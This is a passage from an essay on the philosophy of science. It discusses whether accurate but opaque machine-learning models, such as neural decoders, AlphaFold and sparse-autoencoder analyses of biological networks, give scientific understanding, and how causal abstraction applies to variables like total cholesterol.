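where v₀ is the expected speed, v₁ is the speed that the neurons suggest, and K is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the neurons get. If the cursor should be moving at 10 centimetres a second, the neurons suggest 16, and K is 0.25, then the filter chooses 11.5. The full filter does this for several quantities at once. It is harder to follow than a sum of arrows, but it still assumes a linear relation between firing and movement, so its behaviour remains fairly easy to foresee.

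In 2012 David Sussillo and colleagues, in Krishna Shenoy's laboratory, tried a recurrent neural network instead, which feeds some of its outputs back in as inputs. They trained it to map neural activity to movements without assuming anything about what each neuron represents. Users reached targets faster with it than with a Kalman filter. In 2016 the group compared a newer network with the best Kalman filter then available. The network was faster, more accurate and less affected by changes in the neurons from day to day. A linear decoder can't make good use of months of varied recordings, because no single linear rule fits them all.

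When Chirimuuta wrote, such networks had not yet been shown to work well in everyday tasks with human patients. They have since done much better. In 2021, Francis Willett and colleagues used a recurrent network to decode a man's attempts to write letters with his paralysed hand. He produced 90 characters a minute, about 94 per cent of them correct.

Models of vision have changed in the same way. Early models treated a visual neuron as adding up the light in one part of its field of view and subtracting the light in another. They predicted responses to dots and bars fairly well but failed on natural scenes, as did later models that added inhibition between neurons. McIntosh and colleagues (2016) then trained a neural network on recordings of how retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain, responded to 25 minutes of film. Unlike earlier models, a version trained only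 on flickering noise, like television static, still predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well.

### Chirimuuta's trade-off

Chirimuuta thinks that this kind of research now involves a trade-off between accuracy and understanding. She attributes the intelligibility of the early models to four features. The models are basically linear, so a bigger input has a proportionally bigger effect. They make explicit assumptions about what neurons encode, and they suggest a wiring diagram that could produce the responses. Scientists can also write down the function from input to output, because they chose it.

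The networks predict better because they more closely approximate the complicated, nonlinear function that the neurons compute, but this also makes them lose all four features. Chirimuuta argues that even if someone one day extracted the function from a trained network, it would have far too many terms for anyone to see at a glance what changing one of them would do. Better tools could make networks easier to understand, but she expects networks always to remain harder than the simple models.

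She adds that a network can predict how fast a neuron would have fired if the animal had seen a different picture, but it can't explain why the neuron computes this function rather than another. For the simple models of vision, the explanation was that summing light in this way efficiently encodes what natural scenes contain.

On Chirimuuta's account, neither kind of model describes a mechanism. The layers of the network are not supposed to correspond to groups of real neurons, and the population vector does not describe what makes a neuron fire. The understanding in question is therefore of which function the neurons compute. She expects the trade-off where a system has complex, nonlinear dependencies and scientists want predictions that hold outside the laboratory, as in much medical research, rather than in all of science.

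Her argument assumes that a model that predicts better also represents the neurons' computation better. She calls this reasonable, and often it probably is. But a network can also predict a neuron's firing from something that only accompanies its real input, and then the extra accuracy doesn't help explain what the neuron does.

She thinks the trade-off supports non-factive accounts of understanding, because the models that help scientists understand the cortex are the false ones. Neuroscientists kept using the population vector after experiments had contradicted its assumptions. A defender of factive accounts can reply that what they learned from it was true. Many neurons do fire faster for movements near one direction, and pooling the activity of enough neurons does recover the direction of movement.

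### Understanding a model and understanding the brain

Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, grant that accurate models are often harder to understand, but deny that scientists who use them must understand the brain less. They argue that Chirimuuta conflates how easy a model is to understand with how much it can help someone understand the brain. On their account, a person understands a phenomenon to the extent that they can roughly predict it without exact calculation, answer a wide range of questions about it, and intervene on it. A difficult model may help someone do all of this better than an easy one.

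Their example concerns a system whose behaviour is a single number that depends on five factors. Bob's model adds up the first two. Alice's model approximates the effects of all five, but she works it out in her head, sometimes mixes up the multipliers and always forgets the fifth factor. The multipliers she uses are 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. Suppose the fifth multiplier is 0.1, the third factor is 20 and the other factors are 10. The right answer is 34. Alice gets 33, or 35 if she swaps the second and third multipliers, and Bob gets 20. Bob understands his model perfectly and Alice doesn't fully understand hers, but she grasps the system better.

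This shows that partly understanding an accurate model can be worth more than completely understanding a crude one. But Alice has a great advantage over a neuroscientist with a trained decoder, because her model consists of five multipliers that she can see, while the decoder has thousands of unlabelled weights. Crook and Kästner distinguish between an explanation that is not simple and one that is not given, meaning that someone still has to extract it from the network. Alice's explanation is given, but the neuroscientist lacks a comparable one until someone extracts it. Crook and Kästner acknowledge that how often this is possible is an empirical question.

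Scientists can sometimes learn from networks without reading the weights. Crook and Kästner describe a 2022 experiment on working memory by Kozachkov and colleagues, who trained recurrent networks to hold items in memory during a delay. Only some of the networks had a mechanism that briefly changes the strength of a connection, as happens at real synapses. Both kinds coped with distractions, but those with the mechanism got worse more gradually when they lost connections, and their activity was more like that of the primate prefrontal cortex. Because the networks differed only in this mechanism, the researchers could attribute the results to it. This gave them a good hypothesis about the brain, which someone could test by blocking the mechanism in an animal.

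A network can match the brain in one respect and differ from it in others. People recognise objects mainly by shape, while networks trained to recognise images tend to rely on texture. Crook and Kästner think neuroscientists should use further experiments to decide which features of such networks to accept as a guide to vision and which to reject. Chirimuuta's argument is compatible with this. Her point holds for a scientist who has only the trained decoder and its predictions, and most of the understanding in these examples came from further work that people did with the predictions.

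### What AlphaFold2 has built into it

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and its function largely depends on that shape. Experiments in the early 1960s showed that many proteins, after losing their shape, return to it on their own. The sequence of amino acids therefore determines the shape in most cases, and biologists began trying to compute the shape from the sequence. In a 2020 contest to predict structures that had not yet been published, DeepMind's AlphaFold2 placed the backbone of a typical protein to within about 1 ångström, which is less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method was off by nearly 3 ångströms.

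AlphaFold2 starts from the sequences of related proteins, mostly from other species, lined up position by position. If two positions tend to change together, the residues there probably touch, because a change in one may be harmless only if the other changes too.

The program also keeps a list of numbers for every pair of residues, known as the pair representation. For a chain of 300 residues there are 90,000 ordered pairs. These numbers have to be consistent with one another, since if residue i is 5 ångströms from k, and k is 5 from j, then i and j can't be more than 10 apart. DeepMind's first AlphaFold predicted the distances directly, and nothing ensured that a real shape could have them all. AlphaFold2 instead revises each pair by looking at triangles. In simplified form, one of its steps is

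zᵢⱼ ← zᵢⱼ + Σₖ aᵢₖ bⱼₖ

where zᵢⱼ stands for the numbers that describe the pair i and j, and aᵢₖ and bⱼₖ come from the numbers for the other two sides of the triangle. The sum runs over every residue k, so the step takes in 27 million combinations for a chain of 300. As Lawrence and colleagues point out, these steps don't force the numbers to obey the triangle rule. They give the network a way of relating one pair to another, and training determines what it does with them.

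The last part of AlphaFold2 turns the numbers into a shape. It treats each residue as a rigid piece with a position t and an orientation R. The direction a protein happens to face in the coordinate system has no biological meaning, so this part compares residues by quantities such as

‖(Rᵢa + tᵢ) − (Rⱼb + tⱼ)‖

which is the distance between a point a fixed to residue i and a point b fixed to residue j. Turning or shifting the whole protein changes every R and t but leaves this distance alone. The network therefore never has to learn from examples that a protein turned upside down is the same protein.

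Lawrence and colleagues see compression in AlphaFold2's design, and also dependency modelling, because the pair representation records how residues relate to each other. But the designers built in mostly geometry. The network's layers don't specify that oily residues avoid water or that opposite charges attract, so if AlphaFold2 uses such facts, it learned them from its training examples.

A structure predictor doesn't need built-in geometry either. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024 and which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, has no built-in guarantee that its predictions stay consistent when a structure is rotated. Its engineers instead trained it on randomly rotated copies of each structure.

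### The finished shape and the way to it

Folding is the process by which a protein chain moves into a stable shape, and the structure is that shape. Lawrence and colleagues stress this distinction, but they also propose that AlphaFold2 is a "better-reduced" description of folding than our best physical theories. By reduction they mean a shortcut to the outcome, the opposite of Wolfram's irreducibility. Classical mechanics can describe a folding protein with a few kinds of term, but they report that simulating the motion is still infeasible for proteins of more than about 50 amino acids. AlphaFold2 took weeks to train but predicts a structure in seconds or minutes, with far fewer calculations than a simulation would need.

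AlphaFold is a shortcut to a protein's structure, but it is harder to see it as a reduced description of folding. Unlike a simulation, it doesn't show which parts of the chain come together first, how long that takes, or where the chain can get stuck. Biologists who study folding because of its suspected role in brain diseases need these details. Two versions of a protein could end up in the same shape while one folds a hundred times more slowly, and a perfect prediction of the final structure would not reveal the difference.

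AlphaFold2 calculates quickly, but it is not a short description. It has about 93 million weights, whereas the equations of classical mechanics, even with all the constants for the forces between atoms, fit in a small file. If shorter descriptions gave more understanding, physics would give far more than AlphaFold2. Physics also does better on De Regt's test, because biophysicists can say without a computer that a protein chain will tend to tuck its oily residues inside, but they can't tell anything comparable from AlphaFold2's weights. Lawrence and colleagues concede that the model works as a black box for now, and hope that better mathematical descriptions of such models will change this.

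### Has AlphaFold learned physics?

A model can predict very well without having found the law behind its data. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes a neural network trained on simulated orbits that predicted how planets move but failed to recover the laws that govern them. Testing a model on a different task that depends on the same underlying facts is one way to find out whether it has learned more than its original task.

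Lawrence and colleagues collect some encouraging results of this kind for AlphaFold2. It predicted new versions of the beta solenoid, a coil of repeated strands, that looked chemically plausible and did not occur among the experimentally determined structures. It also gives each residue a confidence score, and low scores identified disordered regions, which have no fixed shape, about as well as the best method made for that purpose. Lawrence and colleagues infer that the model has captured some of the real dependencies that determine structure. This evidence is only suggestive, because few of the new solenoids have been compared with experiments, and a low score may mean only that the related sequences gave no consistent signal, which would be expected in a disordered region even if the model had learned no chemistry.

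Proteins that switch folds are a harder test. Part of the bacterial protein RfaH can form either a pair of helices or a barrel of strands from the same sequence. A model that had learned which shapes are energetically favourable should be able to find both. In 2024 Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues generated more than 280,000 structures of fold-switching proteins with several versions of AlphaFold2 and with AlphaFold 3. They found both folds for only 35 per cent of the proteins whose structures were probably in the training data. In about 280,000 more attempts on seven fold-switching proteins from outside the training data, they succeeded with one. AlphaFold2 also tended to give wrong structures higher confidence scores than the experimentally confirmed alternatives. Chakravarty and colleagues concluded that some of the successes came from memorised structures and not from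 having learned the proteins' energetics.

The results show that AlphaFold's accuracy on ordinary proteins is poor evidence that it has learned physics. But seven proteins is a small sample and fold switchers are rare, so the results don't show that AlphaFold is unreliable for ordinary proteins or that it has learned no physics.

Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill (2025) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, which predict how a protein binds a smaller molecule. They altered the sequence of CDK2, a human enzyme that holds the energy-carrying molecule ATP in a pocket. In one version they replaced all the residues lining the pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of what holds ATP in place. In another they used phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket. All four models still placed ATP in the glycine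 pocket much as before. With phenylalanine the models remained strongly biased towards the original site, and some predictions had overlapping atoms.

The test is a little unfair because the models must put ATP somewhere and cannot report that it would not bind. The expected answer also came from chemical reasoning, because nobody had measured the altered enzymes. But a structure with overlapping atoms is wrong whether or not ATP binds. The simplest explanation is that the models matched the rest of the sequence to a familiar kind of enzyme and put ATP where such enzymes usually hold it. This is useful to a chemist studying a known enzyme, but it would mislead one who wanted to know whether a mutation stops a drug from binding.

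Some newer models learn from more than known structures. Microsoft researchers also trained BioEmu, published in 2025, on over 200 milliseconds of simulated protein motion and on laboratory measurements of stability. For a given sequence, it produces thousands of shapes in roughly the proportions in which the protein should adopt them. Its estimates of the energy differences between shapes are within about 1 kilocalorie per mole of simulations and experiments. This is much closer to the physics than a single structure, and biologists can check its predictions by measuring stability. BioEmu still doesn't show the order in which a chain passes through those shapes or how long that takes.

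## Moving from an explained model to a claim about nature

When scientists can't tell how a trained network works, they often try to explain it afterwards, for example by scoring how much each input contributed to its output. Such an explanation describes the network, so to learn about cells or diseases from it, they also need a reason to think that the network relies on the features and causes that matter in nature. Philosophers disagree about whether that reason depends on understanding the network.

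### Link uncertainty

Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that when scientists can't use a model to understand a phenomenon, the reason is usually link uncertainty, not the model's opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

Her first example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated, a model that nobody finds opaque. It is simple enough to run with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin stays where it is if at least 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square. A coin with eight neighbours therefore stays even when five of them are of the other kind, yet the board still ends up segregated.

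This is a how-possibly explanation, because it shows that mild preferences could produce segregation without racist institutions. It doesn't show that they did so in any real city. In the early 1990s, W. A. V. Clark found limited evidence that such preferences are an actual cause. On Sullivan's account, that evidence allows the model to explain real segregation. It makes no difference whether someone runs the model with coins or on a computer, or which programming language they use. Similarly, a climate scientist whose program needs factorials (such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) doesn't have to know the order in which the computer multiplies the numbers.

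Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or harmless, and its developers reported that it outperformed dermatologists. The link is strong because doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates cancer. Another, called deep patient, learned from the medical records of about 700,000 people to predict 78 diseases. It had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, and its developers suspected the reason was that doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the number of tests reveals little. This suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests rather than the diseases themselves, so the link is weaker.

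The weakest inference from model to nature involves a network that looked at photographs from dating websites and judged which of two people was gay. With five photographs of each person, it was right 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both facial features and sexual orientation. But the network also picked up grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones.

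The comparison makes a good case that evidence about the link matters, but a weaker case that the link for moles is as strong as Sullivan thinks. The medical evidence connects the appearance of moles with cancer, but it doesn't show which features of the pictures the network uses. If doctors tended to lay a ruler beside the moles that worried them before taking the picture, the network might learn to detect rulers, and everything dermatologists know about moles would still be true.

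Sullivan also considers the worry that the outside evidence explains everything and the model adds nothing. She answers that Schelling's model still shows why people with such preferences are likely to end up living apart. This answer works for Schelling's model because anyone can follow its steps from preference to segregation, but it works less well for deep patient, since nobody can follow the steps from a medical record to a diagnosis.

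### Can the model stay closed?

The philosophers Räz and Beisbart accept that a model needs a link to its subject, but they deny that its opacity is harmless. They object to the comparison with factorials because a climate scientist who doesn't know how the computer finds a factorial still knows exactly what a factorial is. Nobody has a comparable description of what a network computes when it recognises handwritten digits. There are 2^784, or about 10^236, possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and the standard training set contains 60,000 labelled images. Schelling also chose the rules of his model, whereas a network's rules come from training.

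Sullivan thinks scientists can learn enough about a network from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the network's answer. Räz and Beisbart reply that each map describes the network's behavior only on one image and small changes to it. Some saliency methods also fail a basic check, because they produce much the same map after someone randomizes the network's weights.

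Räz and Beisbart's main objection is that a model can succeed for the wrong reasons. In a well-known case, researchers trained several models on the records of patients with pneumonia, and one whose rules they could read had learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Those patients did well because hospitals were sending them straight to intensive care. A more accurate neural network had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could see it in the network. Räz and Beisbart conclude that scientists can't explain a phenomenon with a network unless they know why its predictions succeed.

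Sullivan could answer that this is just another case of link uncertainty. Doctors recognised the mistake because they knew how hospitals treat asthma. They could also have found it without looking inside the network, by checking its predictions for asthmatic patients who received ordinary care. But they would have had to think of asthma first, and the readable model drew their attention to it. So reading a model can show scientists which links need evidence, which is very useful, though perhaps not always necessary.

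The rest of the dispute is mostly about how much counts as understanding. Räz and Beisbart grant that a network can add to our knowledge of a subject by finding correlations and suggesting where to look next, but they deny that this explains why anything happens. They also point out that deep patient shows how it is possible to predict schizophrenia from medical records, but not how the disease could arise. This seems right, and it makes deep patient quite different from Schelling's board, which contains a possible cause.

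### What reliability and faithfulness leave out

Suppose that scientists could fully explain a network that made no mistakes. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even this would not entitle them to a claim about how nature works. They describe a chain of approximations,

f ← h ← g

where f is the true relation in nature, h is the trained model and g is an explanation of the model. Reliability is how well h's predictions match the outcomes that f produces. Faithfulness is how well g reports what h computes. Neither compares the way h reaches its answers with the way nature reaches them, and improving either one doesn't change this.

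An accurate explanation of a model may not be true of nature. Networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays are an example. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the edges of the image and on the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The researchers checked this by swapping the letters between a positive and a negative image, which changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The explanation was faithful to the networks, but the letters had nothing to do with the disease. The positive and negative images came from different sources, which marked their films differently. At new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance.

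Testing a network at new hospitals doesn't always expose such a shortcut. Suppose that sick patients everywhere lie in a slightly different position for the X-ray. A network that relies on posture and one that relies on the lungs will make the same predictions on every existing image. To tell them apart, researchers have to find a ward where staff position all patients identically, or edit an image so that a healthy-looking posture goes with diseased lungs. Both tests require knowledge about X-rays that didn't come from the network.

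Finally, Oh and Jin imagine a model that is right about every possible input and uses no shortcuts. It could still work differently from its subject, because many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. For example, suppose that gene C is active only when genes A and B both are. In one kind of cell, the proteins made from A and B join and switch C on. In another, a repressor protein blocks C until A and B together remove it. A network trained on the activity of the three genes would be perfectly reliable for both cells. A faithful explanation would also be the same for both, namely that the network multiplies A by B. Deleting the repressor would distinguish the cells, because C would then be active without A or B only in the second.

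Oh and Jin conclude that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can at most suggest a hypothesis. That hypothesis is worth testing only if it fits with what scientists know from other sources.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the repressor example shows its limit. If biologists delete the repressor and the model correctly predicts what happens, that success is partial evidence for the mechanism. Oh and Jin could answer that someone first had to know that the repressor existed, and that the model might still be wrong about the underlying chemistry. Both points are true of every explanation in biology. Biologists accept that a repressor blocks C without knowing where each of its atoms is. So scientists need outside evidence to move from an explained model to a mechanism, but the argument doesn't imply that this evidence is hard to get.

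### Five laws of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how far a model can predict reliably without learning the underlying structure, in a case where the right answer is known. The Transmitter gave their orbit-predicting network as an example of prediction without laws. They simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict where each planet would go next. On systems it had not seen, the network's R² was above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

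They then trained the network a little further to estimate the force on each planet. By Newton's law this is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had been using something like this law to predict the orbits, a few examples should have been enough. For our own solar system, they gave it 1 per cent of the true forces, and its estimates of the rest were poor.

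Next, they trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. They did this for five different samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which makes no physical sense. Three of the five leave out distance altogether. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in every sample.

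The comparison is a little unfair to the network. Doubling a planet's mass doubles the force on it but hardly changes its orbit, so a record of positions contains almost no information about the mass. No network could have worked out the exact force from that record. But in every sample, a network that had learned gravity should still have estimated forces that fall with the square of the distance.

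Vafa and colleagues think the network had learned many separate rules of thumb, each good enough for predicting positions in some of the data. They found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained on game records nearly always proposed legal moves. When trained further to reconstruct the board, they often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right one. The networks had kept the information they needed for their task but lost other information about the board.

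In 2023, Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravity from a network trained on orbits by building Newton's laws of *motion* into the network's design. This is a good test of Oh and Jin's argument because the missing premise came from outside. Oh and Jin discuss models with built-in causal assumptions, and reply that the designers put in any structure such a model seems to reveal. This is only partly true of the orbit model. The laws of motion relate force to acceleration, but they don't specify how gravity weakens with distance. The researchers assumed the laws of motion, which centuries of experiments support, and learned the law of gravity from the data.

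### Sparse autoencoders

Biologists seldom have anything like Newton's laws to build in, so many of them look inside a trained network for signs of biology. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because a network often uses each one for several purposes. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three features, only one of which is present at a time. It can assign them three directions 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the two neurons read (−1, 1.73), the second feature is present with strength 2. But in this arrangement, called superposition, the first neuron responds to all three features, and its reading of −1 alone could mean that either the second or the third is present.

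A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo superposition. It rewrites the list of numbers x in one layer as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. There are many more features than neurons, but training keeps nearly all of them at zero for any given input. One way to do this is to minimise

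‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

where x̂ is the rebuilt list and λ sets how heavily the training penalises active features. Another way is to keep only the k most active features and set the others to zero.

A sparse autoencoder's description of a network's activity is a kind of lossy compression, although the list of features is longer than the list of neurons. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) applies the method to Geneformer, a network trained on the gene activity of about 30 million cells. Each layer of Geneformer describes a gene in a cell with 1,152 numbers. The autoencoder replaces these with 32 active features out of 4,608. Specifying which 32 are active takes about 270 bits, and recording their strengths takes 32 numbers. This shorter description accounts for 77 to 85 per cent of the variation in the original numbers,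 depending on the layer.

The researcher sets how many features an autoencoder can learn, much as the user of k-means chooses the number of clusters. Kendiukhov counts 82,525 features across Geneformer's 18 layers and takes this to mean that the network represents at least that many biological concepts. But the autoencoders could have produced at most 18 × 4,608 = 82,944 features, so the total mainly reflects the limit the researcher set.

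### How many features match known biology

The best-known work of this kind on proteins is *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024). It studies ESM-2, a network that learns from millions of protein sequences by filling in missing amino acids, and turns the 320 numbers in each of the network's layers into 10,240 features. It then compares these features with the labels in Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database, for such things as binding sites and zinc fingers.

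They scored each match by combining two fractions. Precision is the share of the amino acids picked out by the feature that have the label. Recall is the share of labelled regions in which the feature picks out at least one amino acid. One feature responds to just two positions in a region found in certain enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. These regions are hundreds of amino acids long, so the feature covers only about 1 per cent of their length, but its recall is 100 per cent because it picks out an amino acid in every region. This is a reasonable way to credit precise features, but it means that a feature can be named after a whole region when it marks only two positions in it.

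With this method, up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a Swiss-Prot label, about a quarter of the layer's features, compared with at most 46 neurons. Across all layers, the share was under 20 per cent. When Simon and Zou scrambled ESM-2's weights and repeated the analysis, no features matched the more complex labels. This is strong evidence that ESM-2 learned these patterns from its training.

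Other studies report very different shares, partly because they count matches differently.

| Model | Trained on | Features | Share with a biological label | What counts as a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | Proteins | 10,240 per layer | Under 20%, up to 25% in one layer | Overlap with a Swiss-Prot label |
| Geneformer | Cells | 82,525 | 52.4% | Top 20 genes overrepresented in a known group |
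| scGPT | Cells | 24,527 | 31.0% | The same |
| ESMC | Proteins | 16,384 | 100% | A description written by GPT-5 |

The 100 per cent figure from *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) shows how little a label can mean, because a language model will write a plausible description of almost anything. Simon and Zou also had a language model write descriptions, but they tested each one by having the model use it to predict how strongly the feature would respond to new proteins. The typical correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.72.

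DNA models have similar features. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports that Evo 2, a network trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA, has features for the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes and for prophages, which are viruses inserted into bacterial DNA. An outside test, *LAMBDA*, found that the prophage feature responded cleanly in some genomes and noisily in others. Although nobody trained the feature to find viruses, it scored an impressive 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A program trained to find prophages from Evo 2's internal numbers scored 0.680.

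Kendiukhov went beyond matching labels and tested whether Geneformer's features reflect which genes regulate which. He used data from leukaemia cells in which other researchers had turned down one gene at a time. Of 100 genes, 92 changed at least one feature when turned down. But the changed features corresponded to the genes a regulatory gene is known to control in only 3 of 48 cases. The test was hard to pass because each gene changed only about 2.5 features on average and the list of known targets is incomplete. Still, the result is what one would expect if the network had learned which genes are active together but not which ones act on others.

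### Why a label is not a discovery

When a feature matches an existing label, the network has represented something biologists already knew. The match is evidence about the network, while the information about function, such as that a region binds zinc, comes from earlier experiments. Many database labels are also based on a protein's resemblance to others tested in a laboratory. A network trained on sequences is good at detecting resemblance, so in these cases the match may show only that both methods relied on the same resemblance.

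*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) has a similar weakness. It scores features by how well they match a database of places where regulatory proteins may attach to DNA. The database lists stretches of DNA with the right sequence, whether or not a protein attaches there in living cells.

Features can still reveal labels missing from databases. Simon and Zou found a feature that responds strongly to a short pattern called the Nudix box. All but one of the proteins with a high response were labeled as having this pattern, and another database confirmed that the exception has it too. *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025) found at least 491 missing labels for protein structure in this way. This work is useful, but it mostly adds proteins to categories biologists already have.

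New biology is more likely to come from features that match nothing already catalogued. Many features should go unmatched even if the network is accurate, because biologists have catalogued so little. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main database of short functional patterns in proteins had only about 350 entries in 2025. But an unmatched feature may also reflect a quirk of the training data or of the autoencoder. *SAE-RNA* (2025), which studies a network trained on RNA, warns that features may change with the layer, the sparsity penalty and other settings, and concludes that its features are not yet established as new biological concepts.

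Some laboratory data support features with known labels. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* examined mutations whose effects researchers had already measured. The more positions at which a mutation silenced a labelled feature, the more function the protein had lost. The network that produced the features was not trained on those measurements, so the result makes it more likely that the features track something that matters to the protein, and not just a regularity in sequences.

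The evidence for new findings is thinner. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* examines what keeps small antibody fragments stable when heated. Its features picked out known causes of stability and some amino acids not previously linked to it, but the paper presents the latter only as candidates. One of Simon and Zou's features suggests where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar-carrying molecule, in cases where Swiss-Prot lists no binding site, and they note that this still needs validation. A biologist could replace the amino acids at the suggested site, replace similar ones elsewhere as a control, and measure how well each version binds the molecule. If only the changes at the suggested site weaken binding, and the altered enzyme still folds normally, the feature will have led to a new fact about the enzyme.

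## Which details can be dropped without changing what an intervention does

A cluster, an average or a feature from inside a neural network leaves out most of what researchers measured. An account of a mechanism can safely omit these details if they make no difference to what happens when someone intervenes. Philosophers and computer scientists have made this condition exact, and total cholesterol is a standard example of a quantity that fails it.

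### Total cholesterol

Cholesterol travels in the blood in several kinds of particle, including LDL and HDL. Suppose that LDL promotes heart disease and HDL prevents it, so that a person's risk rises by 2 points for each unit of LDL and falls by 1 point for each unit of HDL. A diet that adds 10 units of LDL raises risk by 20, one that adds 10 units of HDL lowers it by 10, and one that adds 5 units of each raises it by 5. All three diets raise total cholesterol by 10. Total cholesterol is easy to measure, but the effect of raising it depends on how much of the increase is LDL and how much is HDL.

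In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), Spirtes and Scheines called an intervention on total cholesterol ambiguous because it doesn't fix the levels of HDL and LDL, which affect heart disease differently. In their invented population, HDL and LDL are each either high or low, and the total is medium if exactly one of them is high. Someone with a medium total has an 80 per cent chance of heart disease if LDL is high and a 10 per cent chance if HDL is high. With the proportions they chose for each type, 61 per cent of people with a medium total have heart disease. An observational study would find that figure, but a person whose total was set to medium would have either an 80 or a 10 per cent chance.

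A randomised trial in which every patient took the same drug would measure that drug's effect correctly, but the results would not show that another drug could change the total by the same amount and have the opposite effect. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) attribute the conflicting results of early diet experiments to this ambiguity.

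Whether total cholesterol is a good variable depends on the effect being studied. Spirtes and Scheines change the numbers in their example so that the chance of heart disease is 10 per cent when HDL and LDL are both low, 30 per cent when only one is high and 80 per cent when both are. Setting the total to medium then gives a 30 per cent chance whichever one is high. But HDL also causes a second disease in this population, which 90 per cent of people with high HDL have and 20 per cent of the others. The effect on that disease of setting the total to medium is still ambiguous, because it depends on whether HDL is the one that is high.

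Total cholesterol cannot be set separately from its components. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) writes this as a constraint, total = LDL + HDL + VLDL (a third kind of particle). Raising the total then contradicts the other equations, unless the modeller also lets at least one of the three change to match. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that there may be no adequate causal graph of total cholesterol and heart disease. The two are correlated, but in its example an arrow in either direction gives an invalid model.

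### Two routes to the same answer

Rubenstein and colleagues define when a coarse causal model is consistent with a detailed one. Let τ be the rule that turns detailed states into coarse ones, for example by adding LDL and HDL. Let ω be the rule that turns each detailed intervention i into a coarse one, for example "add 10 units of LDL" into "add 10 to the total". The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if

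τ(P_i) = Q_ω(i)

for every allowed intervention i. Here P_i is the probability of each detailed outcome after the intervention, and Q_ω(i) is the probability of each coarse outcome that the coarse model gives for the coarse version of it. In words, intervening and then coarsening must give the same result as coarsening and then intervening.

Total cholesterol fails this test. In the detailed model, adding 10 units of LDL raises risk by 20, while adding 10 units of HDL lowers it by 10. Both raise total cholesterol by 10, so they are the same intervention in the coarse model, which can predict only one change in risk for both, whatever its parameters. The variable 2 × LDL − HDL would pass, because two diets that change it equally always change risk equally.

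The same reasoning applies to the composite variables in single-cell analysis. If genes affect an outcome in a simple additive way, a weighted sum of their activities passes the test only if its weights are proportional to the genes' effects on that outcome. PCA picks the weights that capture the most variance, and these need not be proportional to the effects.

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that when several regulator genes act additively on several target genes, the targets' average activity depends only on the regulators' average activity, provided that each regulator's effects on all the targets add up to the same total. For example, if each unit of regulator 1 adds 1 to the first target and 3 to the second, while each unit of regulator 2 adds 2 to both, then raising either regulator by 10 raises the regulators' average by 5 and the targets' average by 20. If regulator 2 added only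 half a unit to each target, the regulators' average would no longer determine the targets' average.

Rubenstein and colleagues also require that when one intervention adds to another in the detailed model, it does so in the coarse model too. In one of their examples, a coarse variable is the sum of X₁, which is 1 unless someone changes it, and X₂, which varies. Someone holds X₂ at 0, so the sum is 1, and then also sets X₁ to 0, so the sum is 0. In the detailed model, the second step adds to the first. In the coarse model, it replaces the first, because the sum can't be set to both 1 and 0. They exclude such cases because someone who can carry out two steps together in the real system should be able to do so in the coarse model.

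### Which interventions count

The test covers only the interventions that the modeller allows. If every available diet raised LDL and HDL by equal amounts, risk would always rise by half a point per unit of total cholesterol, and total cholesterol would pass the test. It would fail if someone invented a drug that raised only HDL.

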